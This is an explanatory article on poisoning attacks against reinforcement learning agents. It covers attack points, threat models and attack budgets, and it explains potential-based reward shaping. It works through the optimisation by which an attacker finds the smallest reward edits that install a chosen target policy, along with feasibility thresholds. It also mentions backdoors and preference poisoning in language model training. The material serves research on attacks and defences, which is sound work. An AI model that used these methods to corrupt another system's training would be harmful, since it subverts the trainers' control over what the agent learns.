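# Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Through Rewards and Induced Policies, and the Methods for Verifying Resilience

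## What can an attacker change when an agent learns from rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by trial and error, without being told which actions are right. After it acts, it receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots, recommender systems and, with rewards derived from human judgements, language models. Because the agent learns what counts as good behaviour entirely from outside signals, a person who can alter those signals may be able to choose how it behaves.

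In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it updated itself from its conversations. Users corrupted it, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives Tay as its first example of a real poisoning attack. *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021) sketches a reinforcement learning version, in which a chatbot compliments a user and uses the mood of the reply as its reward. If a malicious user replies angrily, the chatbot counts the compliment as a mistake.

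### The learning loop

Suppose a warehouse cart starts each run at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches a nearby shelf, earns a reward of 5, and the run ends. If it turns right, it enters an aisle and earns no reward. From the aisle, a left turn takes it to the loading dock, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, while a right turn takes it back to the junction with no reward.

The junction and the aisle are states, and the turns are actions. Together with the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, they make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of such a task. A policy π is the cart's rule for picking a turn in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, going right and then left returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while going left immediately returns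 5. The best policy is therefore to turn right at the junction and left in the aisle.

The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Under the best policy the left turn in the aisle has a Q-value of 10, the right turn at the junction 9 and the left turn there 5. A cart that knew these numbers would only have to pick the larger one in each state. It does not know them, and Q-learning is a way of estimating them from experience. Each step leaves a record of four items: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The agent then adjusts one estimate:

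Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

α sets how far the estimate moves at each update. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. The first left turn in the aisle earns a reward of 10, which raises its estimate to 5. When the cart next turns right at the junction, the estimate for that turn rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. Further visits move the two estimates towards 10 and 9, provided the cart keeps exploring, which means sometimes trying a turn that does not look best. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, and many such systems train on batches of stored past records. With either a table or a network, the update does not check whether r is genuine.

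### Where interference can enter

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four parts: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation of it, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker positioned between the agent and the environment can corrupt the state, observation, action or reward. Attackers can also target the environment's transition rules, the stored records and other agents in the environment.

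| Point of attack | What the attacker alters | In the cart's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The number that reaches the learner | The left turn at the junction reports 10 instead of 5, and so beats the right turn's 9 |
| Observations | What the agent perceives, not where it is | The cart stands at the junction, the camera shows the aisle, and the cart turns left |
| Executed actions | The action, after the agent has chosen it | The cart chooses right and the motors turn left |
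| Transition dynamics | The probabilities of reaching each next state | Half of all right turns at the junction end in a dead end, which cuts their Q-value to 4.5 |
| Stored data | The records from which the agent trains | Someone edits the log between training rounds |
| Other agents | The behaviour of whoever shares the environment | A second cart blocks the aisle whenever the first approaches |

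An attacker can also exploit these openings physically. Behzadan and Munir (2018) give the example of a self-driving car in *The Faults in Our π∗s*. If the car's reward depends on its distance to a destination, an attacker can falsify the reward by sending false GPS signals. An attacker can also blind the car's cameras with lasers or alter its path by moving obstacles on the road. Tampering with one part of the learning process affects the others too. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces how an altered observation changes the action, which changes the reward and the next state, and the learner then evaluates its policy on all of them.

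The categories also overlap. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) compares an attacker who records the cart's right turn as a left turn with one who makes the motors turn right when the cart has chosen left. In both cases, the learner trains on a record that attributes the consequences of a right turn to a left turn. An agent can easily defend itself against the edited log because it knows which action it chose, but it may never learn what its motors did. Editing the log can also have much the same effect on the learner as changing the environment's dynamics. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) describes an attack that leaves the environment unchanged but replaces some of the recorded next states with others that could have followed, so the learner trains as though the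 dynamics were different.

An attacker who overrides actions has less power than one who rewrites observations or the environment, according to *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), because overriding an action affects what the learner sees only indirectly, and a short list of actions leaves the attacker little choice. Combining types of attack can make up for such limits. With several learners in one environment, *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that attacks on actions alone and on rewards alone are limited, and gives a mixed attack that succeeds.

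Stored data matter most when the agent learns offline, from a fixed dataset, without acting during training. For language models, that dataset may consist of people's preferences between answers, which are the target in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). An attacker can also work through other agents, the only channel that requires no tampering with equipment or files. *TrojanTO* (2025) cites the best-known case, from 2023, in which researchers defeated a superhuman Go program with an adversarial policy, an opponent trained to exploit it.

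### Shaping, poisoning and induction

A designer might give the cart a small bonus for entering the aisle so that it discovers the dock sooner. This is reward shaping, which means adding to or changing a reward function to influence how or what an agent learns. Reward poisoning is the same operation carried out against the interests of whoever trains the agent. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an adversary's use of a limited budget to bring the learned policy into line with the adversary's own objectives. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) points out that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, the problem of designing training data that lead a learner to a chosen result, with the adversary as the teacher.

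Policy induction is an outcome in which the learner ends up with a policy that the attacker chose in advance, called the target policy π†. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, first used the term for an attacker who could alter the pixels of a video game but not its score. Li and colleagues apply it to both poisoned rewards and poisoned transitions. This wider sense is more useful because the trainer is left with the same unwanted policy whichever channel the attacker uses. It also separates the attacker's method from the result. For example, an attacker who feeds the cart random rewards until it learns nothing has poisoned its rewards without inducing any particular policy. An attacker can also induce a left turn without changing any rewards, by sending half of the cart's right turns into a dead end.

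### Timing and goal

If an attacker shows the trained cart a picture of the aisle while it stands at the junction, the cart turns left. It turns right again once the picture is removed, because its Q-values never changed. If the attacker had instead poisoned the rewards during training, the cart would keep turning left long after the attacker had gone. Rakhsha and colleagues make the same distinction between test-time attacks, which perturb the data a finished policy acts on, and training-time attacks, which change the policy itself. False observations can do harm in either phase, but false rewards ordinarily do harm only during training, because a policy that has stopped learning no longer uses them. An agent that keeps learning in service stays exposed. A backdoor involves both phases, because the attacker installs the behaviour during training but it appears only when the agent observes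 a chosen trigger.

The attacker's goal matters as much as when it attacks. McMahan and colleagues express this goal as a reward function for the attacker. An attacker that only wants to do damage receives −r whenever the victim receives r. An attacker that wants the victim to follow a target policy π† receives 1 when the victim's action matches π† and 0 otherwise, regardless of the victim's return. With either reward function, the attacker's task against a fixed victim is another MDP, which standard planning or reinforcement learning methods can solve.

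The two goals may look quite different to the trainer. The cart that always turns left gets a return of 5 on every run, well short of 9, but a trainer who does not know that 9 is possible might see nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues, writing mainly about classifiers, observe that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in ordinary metrics, while poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is "notoriously challenging to defend against".

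### Knowledge and budget

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. It covers the attack's timing and goal, what the attacker knows, and how much the attacker may change. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with agents that plan using a learned model of their surroundings, treats an attack claim as meaningless without a threat model.

"White-box" commonly means that the attacker has full knowledge and "black-box" that it has little or none, but in reinforcement learning an attacker may know about the learner, its environment, or both, so two papers may use the same label for attackers with rather different powers. The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' work knows every true reward and transition probability but not the learning algorithm. Li and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities either, and needs only a list of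 which states can follow which. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, and they are mainly useful for testing a defence against the worst case. Zhang adds that the problem inherently favours a white-box attacker, which sees both the environment and the learner's strategy, while the learner doesn't know the attacker and has to learn because it doesn't know the environment.

The attack budget can limit each single change, the total, or the number of altered records or actions. For rewards, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up every alteration over T episodes of H steps:

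C = Σₜ Σₕ | r − r̂ |

where r is the true reward at that step and r̂ the one the learner receives. How one counts can decide which attack looks cheap. Suppose an attacker wants the cart to turn left at the junction. Raising the reward for the left turn from 5 to 10 would do it, and so would lowering the reward for the right turn from 0 to −5, which brings its Q-value down to 4. On paper both change one entry by 5, and the largest single change is the usual measure for attacks on an agent that plans offline. For an agent that learns while it acts, Rakhsha and colleagues regard the running total as the relevant measure, and here the two attacks part company. The attacker who rewards left turns pays 5 on every run for ever. The attacker who penalises right turns pays only when the cart tries one, which a competent learner does less and less. Budgets need not be numerical, either: McMahan and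 colleagues allow any set of feasible manipulations, for example only those images that resemble the true one.

### Where the official taxonomy puts these attacks

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists reinforcement learning as one of several ways of learning but gives it no attack classes of its own, so classifying attacks on it takes some interpretation. False rewards, edited logs and false observations during training are data poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues consider applicable to all kinds of learning. Showing false observations to a trained policy is evasion. Installing a target policy is an integrity violation, because the system then serves the adversary's objective, while destroying the agent's performance altogether is closer to an availability breakdown. Rewriting the policy's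 parameters directly is model poisoning and doesn't require a learning loop.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities, including control of training data, test data, the model and source code. None of the six obviously covers jamming a motor, moving a shelf or sending in a hostile second cart.

### Four kinds of assurance

Empirical testing, which means attacking the agent and measuring the damage, can prove a weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence of resilience. *Towards Safe World Models* does not count tests with random corruption, or tests of one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence, as evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Experience with image classifiers supports this rule. Vassilev and colleagues cite a single study that circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks to suit them.

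Robust learning changes the training algorithm to reduce the harm that limited corruption can do. Its guarantees are theorems that bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, provided the attacker alters no more than a stated share of the records or changes the rewards by no more than a stated total. Zhang describes the learner as a player who must move first and can only prepare for the worst adversary.

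A certificate is a proved bound on how far an attack of a stated size can change a policy's actions or return. For example, it might guarantee that no disturbance of a given camera image below a certain size, called the certified radius, will change how the cart turns. One common technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most likely output. Vassilev and colleagues note that, for classifiers, this technique typically certifies only some inputs and somewhat reduces accuracy.

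Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds in every case within a defined set, for instance that the cart never enters the loading bay while a lorry is reversing. Such a property depends on both the policy and its surroundings, so the proof needs a model of the warehouse, and it applies to a real cart with worn wheels only as far as the model describes one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, verification of neural networks also scales poorly, takes a lot of computation and supports only a limited range of operations. They also present verification as one more way of certifying a network, so the distinction between verification and certificates is partly a matter of convention.

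Which of these to choose depends on the threat model, and a guarantee against one attack may be worthless against another. For example, a cart that learned from poisoned rewards to turn left at a junction might still turn left however its camera is disturbed. A certificate that its policy is robust to camera disturbances would then be correct, even though the attacker induced that policy.

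## When does changing the rewards change the best policy?

Trainers often alter reward functions, usually to speed up learning. Some alterations also change the best policy, and it isn't always obvious which ones will. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

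A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a class of additions to the reward function that can never cause this mistake. The theorem also matters for security, because an attacker who wants a fully trained agent to follow a new policy has to make a change outside that class.

### A bonus that keeps the agent from finishing

Suppose an agent starts one step away from a checkpoint, and the checkpoint is one step away from the goal. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 0.9. To help the agent find its way, the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for entering the checkpoint. Going straight to the goal now returns 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. But the agent can also step back to the start and enter the checkpoint again, every second step, for ever:

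0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.81² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58

Circling is worth more than finishing, so an agent that learns the best policy for these rewards never reaches the goal. Even at the checkpoint, stepping back is worth 0.9 × 1.58, or about 1.42, while reaching the goal is worth only 1.

A bonus of 0.2 would have been harmless, because circling would return 1.05 and finishing would return 1.1. The best policy changes when the bonus exceeds about 0.21. A designer who tried 0.2, saw that it helped, and raised it to 0.3 would get an agent that never finishes.

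Designers still run into this problem when they ask a language model to write the reward function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs in tasks that are supposed to end. A bonus the agent can collect only once avoids the endless loop but can still change which route the agent prefers.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng and colleagues' remedy is to charge the agent for leaving a place that it was paid to enter. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

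F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potentials the designer picks, this addition preserves the set of optimal policies. To see why, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term, so the sum collapses like a telescope. After T steps, all that remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first part vanishes if the run ends in a state with a potential of zero. It also vanishes if the run goes on for ever, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. The extra rewards therefore change the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Applying the same sum to a run that begins with action a in state s gives

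Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the Q-value under the shaped rewards. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy, which means that shaping of this kind preserves near-optimal policies too. In fact, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note, it leaves the entire ranking of policies by return unchanged.

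In the checkpoint example, the designer can set the potential of the checkpoint to 1/3 and that of every other state to zero. Entering the checkpoint still adds 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 to the reward, but leaving it now subtracts 1/3. One full circuit returns 0.3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. Going straight to the goal returns 0.3 + 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.9, as it did before the designer added anything.

The size of a change in rewards does not determine whether the best policy changes. If the designer gave the aisle in the warehouse a potential of 1,000, the cart would receive 900 for entering it and lose 1,000 on leaving. Turning right and then left would still return 900 + 0.9 × (10 − 1,000) = 9.

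Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from shaping, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the starting state has a potential of −1, and the goal has a potential of zero. A two-step loop back to the start then earns 0.81 × (−1) + 1 = 0.19 from shaping. Looping forever earns a total of 1, the same as walking to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly states that parts of a loop may earn something, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

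A nonzero potential in a final state can change the best policy. Suppose the designer of the warehouse cart assigns a potential of 6 to the shelf, where a left turn at the junction ends the run, and zero to every other state. The left turn is now worth 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4, more than the 9 available at the loading dock. Because the run ends at the shelf, no later step subtracts the bonus. The usual safeguard is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends a run.

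### What shaping does change

If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, its benefit must be that the agent finds that policy faster. A course at Brown University (2024) gives the example of balancing a pole on a cart. If the only penalty is for crashing, the agent learns nothing until it has crashed. With a potential that falls as the pole tilts, the agent learns much sooner that tilting is bad.

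Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping in Q-learning is equivalent to starting with different Q-value estimates. He compared a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its Q-value estimates. If both go through the same experiences, they make identical updates. Under almost all the usual exploration rules, they also choose their next action with identical probabilities.

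If the initial estimates are too low, an agent may take time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once. An attacker who could add only potential-based rewards might therefore waste a lot of training, and might leave the agent with a bad policy if the trainer gave up early. But the attacker could not change which policies are optimal, and so could not choose the policy of an agent that trains until it finds the best one.

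### Safe in every environment, or only in this one

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates in full. If F is not potential-based, then there exist transition probabilities and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. Such an addition must therefore fail in some environment, but it can be harmless in others. The checkpoint bonus of 0.2 is not potential-based, yet it does no harm when the goal is worth 1. If the goal were worth 0.5, finishing would return 0.65 and circling 1.05, so the bonus would make the agent circle instead of finishing. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can rely only on potential-based additions and on multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

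Knowing only a little about the environment may not give a designer more safe ways to change the rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) considers a designer who knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each move is. For certain layouts, potential-based terms are still the only safe additions. Knowing the whole task does allow more changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes every transformation that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

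Researchers have also tried to add arbitrary bonuses without changing the optimal policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward function into a potential-based one, with potentials that depend on the state, action and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can still change the optimal policy, and proposed instead shrinking the extra rewards to zero by the end of training.

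The theorem is harder to apply to language models. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards each step by how much it improves an estimate of the final outcome. This reward has the form of a potential difference, but the method applies it to groups of whole attempts, and the estimates are approximate. *TACO* therefore uses the theorem to argue that its design is sound, but does not claim that the guarantee covers the whole training process. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping only as a model of what a good step-by-step reward should look like, because the exact guarantee would require knowing the true value of every state.

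### The smallest change that installs a policy

An attacker wants the opposite of what the theorem protects. It has a target policy π† and needs rewards under which π† is the best policy, preferably rewards so close to the original ones that nobody notices. If R̄ is the original reward function and R the altered one, the attacker solves this problem:

minimise ‖R − R̄‖

subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

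The Q-values here are calculated under R. ‖R − R̄‖ measures the size of the change, often as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The margin ε makes the target policy the only optimal one, so the agent can't choose another policy by breaking a tie. Potential-based terms lower both sides of the constraint by the same Φ(s), so they don't help the attacker meet it.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) gives a version that compares whole policies by their expected return. The attacker only needs to check π† against the policies that differ from it in a single state. With ten states and four actions, there are 30 of these among more than a million alternatives. This version has exactly one solution when every policy visits every state. Without that condition the problem can be infeasible, because changing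 the action in a state that the agent never reaches does not change its return.

The smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The agent would choose the first action, but the attacker wants it to prefer the second by a margin of ε = 0.1. Both actions lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter, and the attacker must raise the second reward by 1.1 relative to the first. The attacker could do this by changing only the second reward, from 0 to 1.1. If the size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, that attack has size 1.1. Lowering the first reward by 0.55 and raising the second by 0.55 is a smaller attack, with size √(0.55² + 0.55²), or about 0.78. The rewards become 0.45 and 0.55.

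If the attacker instead wants to minimize the sum of the absolute changes, it has no reason to prefer either attack, because the changes total 1.1 in both.

### Poisoning a batch of data

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applied this program to agents that learn offline. Its first victim counts how often each action led to each next state, averages the rewards recorded for each action, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. The attacker sees the whole dataset, knows how the victim learns, and can change any recorded reward but nothing else.

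Against this learner, some set of altered rewards will install any target policy at all. Ma and colleagues prove it by working backwards. Once the transition probabilities are fixed and γ is below 1, every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The attacker can therefore start from a table in which the target action is worth ε in every state and everything else is worth 0. The formula then gives a reward of (1 − γ)ε for each target action and −γε for each of the others. These rewards ignore the original ones completely, so they are rarely the cheapest, but they show that a solution exists. A limit on the size of the changes can still rule it out.

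The worse the target policy is, the more the attacker must change the rewards. Let Δ be ε plus the largest amount, over all states, by which the best rival action beats the target action in the clean data. If the attacker minimizes its largest single reward change, that change lies between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ. In the two-action example, Δ is 1.1, and if the run ends after one action, so that γ is effectively zero, both limits equal 0.55. With γ = 0.9, the upper limit is 19 times the lower one, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the change needed. The attacker can still calculate both limits from the clean data before attacking.

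The first of the paper's four experiments compares an attack with potential-based shaping. The agent has two states. In each, it can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The attacker wants the agent to move every time.

| Rewards in both states | Staying pays | Moving pays | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | Always stay |
| After potential-based shaping | 0 | −1 | Always stay |
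| After the attack | 0 | 1 | Always move |

Shaping and the attack both change every reward by exactly 1, so the squared measure gives 2 for both. Yet shaping leaves the best policy unchanged while the attack reverses it, so the size of the changes alone can't distinguish them. Shaping also did what its designers intended, since the agent's planning settled after a single round of calculation.

The next two experiments used mazes. In one, the attacker diverted the agent from its best route to another route to the same goal. The changes to the rewards had a size of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. The other maze had a nearby goal worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 2. Each step carried a penalty of 1, so the best policy was to go to the nearby goal. The attacker sent the agent to the distant goal with changes of size 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards.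 In both mazes, the attacker mostly raised rewards along the new route and lowered them along the old one.

The final victim was a controller for a simulated vehicle, which learned from 400 records to drive to a given point and stop. After the attack, it learned to stop somewhere else, and its policy matched the attacker's to the precision reported. The overall size of the changes to the rewards was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. A typical change was about 0.04, while the typical size of a reward was above 5. The controller models its costs with a quadratic formula, so the attacker could only target a policy that was optimal for some cost function of that form.

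These results show that small edits to stored rewards can be enough, but the conditions favoured the attacker. It knew the data and the learning method, and the first three datasets held only one record for each action in each state. The total cost can also obscure a conspicuous edit. In the first maze, a single change of 2.139 at the goal accounts for about two thirds of the squared cost and exceeds the reward of 2 for reaching it. An attacker who minimises the sum of absolute changes can instead confine the poisoning to a small fraction of the records, which Ma and colleagues suggest may be easier to carry out and harder to detect. The following year, Rakhsha and colleagues extended the approach to attacks on transition dynamics and on agents that learn while they act.

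### Teaching with the same equations

In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) had already studied much the same problem with well-meaning parties in place of the attacker. Their examples are a teacher who offers gold stars for solved problems, parents who want their child to come home after school, and a firm that offers discounts to its customers. Each can add rewards but cannot dictate what the other person does. To ensure that the desired behaviour is the only best choice, Zhang and Parkes can require it to beat every alternative by a margin ε, as the attacker does.

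Their teacher also has a spending limit and cannot give negative incentives. Under the same rules, the teacher in the two-action example could not lower the first reward and would have to raise the second from 0 to 1.1. In *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) use a linear program, a standard type of optimisation that computers handle efficiently, to find the incentives when the teacher has already decided on a policy and knows the learner's own rewards. The attack on the two-state agent and the mazes also has linear constraints.

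The problem gets much harder if the teacher knows only what it values and has to work out which policy to teach. Zhang and Parkes prove that this version is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Their proof uses an agent that passes a row of items and can pick up each one. Carrying an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and benefits the teacher by the item's value, so the teacher has to add enough reward to offset the weight. Choosing which items to add reward for on a fixed budget is the knapsack problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

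Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, met the same difficulty when trying to keep an agent from certain actions, such as stepping on the edge of a cliff. They call their problem a dual of reward poisoning. The designer looks for a small reward change after which every nearly optimal policy avoids the forbidden actions, while the agent still performs well on its original task. If the designer ignores performance and allows only one policy, the problem becomes the same as the attacker's. When many policies are acceptable, even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard. An attacker with one target policy can therefore have an easier computation than a designer who would accept any safe policy.

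Banihashem and colleagues also use the attack program to find a good policy to teach. Their search repeatedly runs an approximate version of it to estimate how much the rewards would have to change for the agent to adopt each candidate policy. In one of their tests, the agent could reach a goal worth 10 or one worth 5, and a forbidden action led to a third goal worth 50. The search selected the route to the goal worth 5 because teaching the route to the goal worth 10 required larger changes to the rewards. The paper also gives an exact solution for tasks in which actions do not affect what happens next. If the first of the two actions in the earlier example is forbidden and the second allowed, with the same margin of 0.1, that solution sets the rewards to 0.45 and 0.55. A designer protecting an agent from a dangerous action would make the same changes as an attacker diverting it from a good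 one.

The second maze that Ma and colleagues used could also be an example of teaching. The attacker sends the agent to the goal with the larger prize, which is what a designer who cared more about the prize than the length of the journey would want.

Minimal changes to the rewards leave a recognisable pattern. In the two-action example, the altered rewards differ by exactly the margin ε, and Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic base a defence on such regularities. But a teacher who wanted to change as little as possible would leave the same pattern, so to tell teaching from poisoning, a trainer has to know who made the change and whether that person had permission.

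## How much must the rewards change, and when is the attack impossible?

An attacker who can rewrite stored rewards without limit can install any policy, but a trainer may notice rewards far outside the usual range. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits the change to each reward to at most Δ, and works out which values of Δ allow an attack on a learning agent to succeed.

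The victim uses Q-learning, usually taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. The attacker knows the environment and sees the victim's whole table of estimates before each reward change. The attack is feasible if the expected number of steps on which the table's highest-rated actions differ from the target policy's is finite, so that the victim eventually adopts the target policy permanently. If the attack is infeasible for this attacker, it is also infeasible for any attacker who knows less.

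### How far a limited attack can move the estimates

Suppose the attacker adds Δ to every reward. The return of every policy then rises by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ)

which is 10Δ when γ = 0.9. Subtracting Δ from every reward lowers each return by the same amount. In the long run, no other attack can move the estimates further than this.

To prove it, imagine two more learners that start with the victim's estimates and go through the same states and actions. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other always receives the true reward minus Δ. The victim's reward lies between theirs at every step, so its estimates stay between theirs after every update. The two imaginary learners have reward functions that never change, so the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to them. After enough steps, the victim's estimates Q_t therefore satisfy

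Q\*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q_t(s, a) ≤ Q\*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

where Q\* is the table of Q-values for the best policy under the true rewards. The theorem assumes that the victim keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate α shrinks at a suitable pace. The victim's own estimates don't have to settle down.

An attacker who wants to reverse the order of two actions can lower one estimate by Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the other by the same amount. If the gap between them is more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), the order survives. Zhang and colleagues derive two thresholds from this:

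- Δ₁ is ½(1 − γ) times the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action and the runner-up. If Δ is below Δ₁, the victim ends up with the best policy whatever the attacker does.
- Δ₂ is ½(1 − γ) times the largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the target action. If Δ is below Δ₂, the attacker cannot install the whole target policy, although it may still spoil the victim's behaviour in some states.

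A third threshold, Δ₃, is ½(1 + γ) times the largest gap in Q-value between the best action and the target action. If Δ is above Δ₃, an attack always exists. The attacker designs a table of Q-values that raises every target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers every other action by the same amount, then calculates the rewards that would produce it. Each reward changes by at most the change in its own Q-value plus γ times the change in the value of the next state. This adds up to at most (1 + γ) × Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ, so the attack stays within the limit. The target action gains 2Δ/(1 + γ) on the other actions, which is more than the largest gap, so it becomes the best action in every state.

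*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* uses the same two factors, ½(1 − γ) and ½(1 + γ), to bound how much an attacker must change the stored data. The theorems do not cover values of Δ between Δ₂ and Δ₃.

The earlier example shows how much this leaves open. It has one state and two actions, and the attacker wants the agent to prefer the action with reward 0 to the one with reward 1. With γ = 0.9, the good action has a Q-value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the bad one 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gap is 1, so Δ₁ is 0.05 and Δ₃ is 0.95. But the attacker only has to lower the good action's reward and raise the bad action's reward by slightly more than 0.5 each at every step.

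No attack can succeed here with Δ below 0.5. While the victim prefers the bad action, its estimate B for that action can't stay above 10Δ, and its estimate for the good action can't stay below 1 − Δ + 0.9B. The bad action can keep the higher estimate only if B is at least 10(1 − Δ), which requires Δ to be at least 0.5. The true threshold is therefore ten times Δ₁ and about half of Δ₃.

Δ₁ is so low because it is calculated as if the attacker could move the two estimates 10Δ each in opposite directions. To raise an estimate by 10Δ, the attacker has to raise the rewards at every future step. In this example both actions share the same future, so most of the change moves both estimates in the same direction.

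Zhang and colleagues suggest a defence based on Δ₁: designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply every gap by ten, but this helps only if the attacker's limit does not grow with the rewards.

### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

The paper's main example is a row of five states with the goal at the right end. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1, so the best policy is to go right. The attacker wants the agent to go right everywhere except in the far-left state, where it should keep going left into the wall. In that state, with γ = 0.9, going right is worth about 0.385 and going left about 0.247. The gap of 0.139 gives Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0.0069 and Δ₃ = 0.132.

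The attack behind Δ₃ is fixed, which means that the change to a reward depends only on the state and the action, not on what the agent has learned so far. Under such an attack, the agent can learn nothing about the far-left state until it goes there. The agent starts next to the goal and, once it has learned to go right, steps left only when it explores, on about one step in 20. On average it needs about 8,000 steps to reach the far-left state, and with one more state in the row it would need about 150,000. This number grows exponentially with the length of the row. Zhang and colleagues judge an attack by the number of steps on which the agent does not yet have the target policy, and for the fixed attack that number grows exponentially too.

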